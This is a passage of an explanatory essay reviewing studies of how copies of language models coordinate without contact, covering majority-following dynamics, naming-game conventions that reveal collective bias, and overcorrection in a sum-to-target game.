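Private random numbers still leave some collisions. Two copies that toss coins to choose between two tasks will take the same task half the time, whereas roles assigned beforehand would prevent this. Having a good reason to choose a task can also make collisions more likely. When the first group chose among the website's twelve projects, all 40 copies took the same one. One of them explained that it could finish and check that project in a single night, a reason that applied equally to the other 39.

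### Following the majority

Copies that can see one another's choices have a chance to correct a mismatch. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied how groups of such copies reach agreement in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026). Each copy started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. At each step, the program picked one copy, showed it all the others' current choices, and asked it to choose again. The copies had no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, and ScienceAlert reports that they didn't remember earlier rounds.

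Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority anyway. Let m be the share of the group on the first option minus the share on the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that a copy chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At zero, the copies choose at random.

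If 60% of the group is on the first option, m is 0.2. A copy with a β of 1 then chooses the first option 60% of the time, which only maintains the lead. With a β of 3.75, it does so 82% of the time, so the lead grows. Any β above 1 can therefore produce a lasting majority, but unanimity requires a higher β. Even when everyone agrees, a copy will choose the other option with probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N copies, the expected number of dissenters falls below one when β is greater than (ln N)/2. This threshold, which De Marzo and colleagues also use, is about 2.0 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000.

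For most models, β also shrank as the group grew, so groups above a certain size were very unlikely to agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 copies, the largest group they tried. When 150 copies of Llama failed to agree, the researchers divided them according to their choices and repeated the process until the groups were stable. One stable group had 25 members.

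The paper compares these group sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 200 relationships, and concludes that some models can coordinate in larger groups than people can. But nobody gave a few hundred people the same task, and people who could see how everyone else had voted might well agree in groups much larger than 200. The evidence for 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo is also weak, since the preprint's timing for that size comes from a single run. More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, so these results, which come from models dating from 2024 or earlier, may understate what current models can do.

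A group whose members agree may still disagree with another group of the same kind. In this experiment, the starting choices were random and the formula gives neither option an advantage, so each option should win about half the time, and two separate groups should agree only about half the time.

### Whether two separate groups settle on the same word

The outcome is more predictable if copies lean slightly towards one option. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game from *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). In each encounter, two copies chosen at random from a group each say one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they say the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy remembers only its last five encounters. After enough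 encounters, the whole group usually says the same word.

Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to say each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated large groups using these probabilities instead of calling the model each time. The table shows results for GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African". The last column, calculated from the second, gives the chance that two groups with no contact would settle on the same word.

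| Copies in each group | Chance that a group settles on "African" | Chance that two groups match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 60% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

A single copy of GPT-4o showed no preference between the words before it had met anyone. The preference appeared in how copies responded to their encounters. In a small group, a few lucky matches could decide the result either way. In a large group, luck averaged out and the slight pull towards "African" always won. (The last row is rounded to three figures.)

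Two large groups of copies could therefore share a convention without any contact, precedent or agreement. Oberlin's telephone users could have ended up with the opposite rule if enough of them had started with it. In Lewis's terms, "White" would have served these copies just as well, but a large group that starts without a history would practically never settle on it.

It is hard to predict a group's outcome by testing one copy. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two pairs of words, large Llama groups often failed to agree.

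Groups running on different models can also settle on different words. Choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen groups and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups settled on "his", although single copies of the four models had started with nearly the same leanings. In these cases, larger groups would make a mismatch more likely, because each group would become more certain to settle on its own model's word.

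A larger group made agreement harder in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment but made the result more predictable in Flint and colleagues' experiment. Each copy saw the whole group in the first experiment, but only one partner at a time in the second. Flint and colleagues also chose words they already knew to be sensitive to bias. Two groups choosing between more neutral labels might need to be much larger to match reliably, if they ever did.

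### Sharing out a correction

In some tasks, group members receive the same information but shouldn't all respond to it fully. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number and the total has to equal a hidden target. The players can't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

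Suppose the sum of three players' numbers is 12 too low. If each adds 12, the sum will be 24 too high. If each then subtracts 24, it will be 48 too low. They could have corrected the original error by adding 4 each, or by having one player add 12 while the other two did nothing. The second solution requires them to take different roles, although they have all received the same message.

Maini and colleagues compared groups of 2 to 17 models with data from an earlier experiment on people. When the feedback included the size of the error, groups of people tended to correct slightly too little, and groups of models tended to correct too much. Groups of two or three people took 4.3 rounds on average. Groups running on a single model took between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and on whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some medium and large groups of models did not find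 the answer within the 15-round limit.

Some people kept the same number throughout a game, which left fewer players to correct the error. With this kind of feedback, 4% of players did so in small groups and 19% in the largest. No player in the model groups did. People also improved with practice, while most of the models didn't.

Identical weights can't fully explain the models' difficulties, because mixed groups of different models did even worse, with small ones taking 13.8 rounds. When players learned only whether the total was too high or too low, though, small groups of every model tested needed fewer rounds than people did. The human data include only four groups of ten or more. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind today's best.

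### Different prompts and histories

Copies doing real work usually have different inputs. One may have spent an hour on a contract and another on a computer program before both need to choose the same file name. Few studies test whether copies with different prompts or histories can match without contact. Artificial Wasteland gave its copies different names and tokens only when they were supposed to differ.

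Foster's results provide some indirect evidence, because he varied the order of the actions in the prompt. With equal prizes, copies chose the first action listed, so two copies that saw opposite orders would nearly always have made different choices. With the $80 prize, most models chose Top whatever the order, so two copies would usually have matched. A difference in context therefore seems to matter most when the copies have no other reason to prefer one option, which is often the case in a coordination game.

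A copy's own past choices can also affect what it does next. Foster told models to choose each of two actions with probability 1/2 and showed them a record of their earlier choices. Five of the six models then switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Two such copies would probably both switch each time, so they would keep matching if they had last chosen the same action and keep differing if they had not.

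The copies in the naming game all had different memories, and large groups still agreed. But those memories came from encounters within the group, so each copy could learn from them what others were saying. A copy gets no such information from an hour spent on a contract. Maini and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Riedl that used prompts to give models different personas in a similar group task, but its players also received feedback during the task.

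A more direct test would be to give copies of one model long, unrelated conversations and then ask each for a number from 1 to 100, with and without telling them to match. In *The Same Dice*, all 40 copies answered 37 when they had identical prompts and were simply asked for a number, so any drop in agreement would be easy to see.
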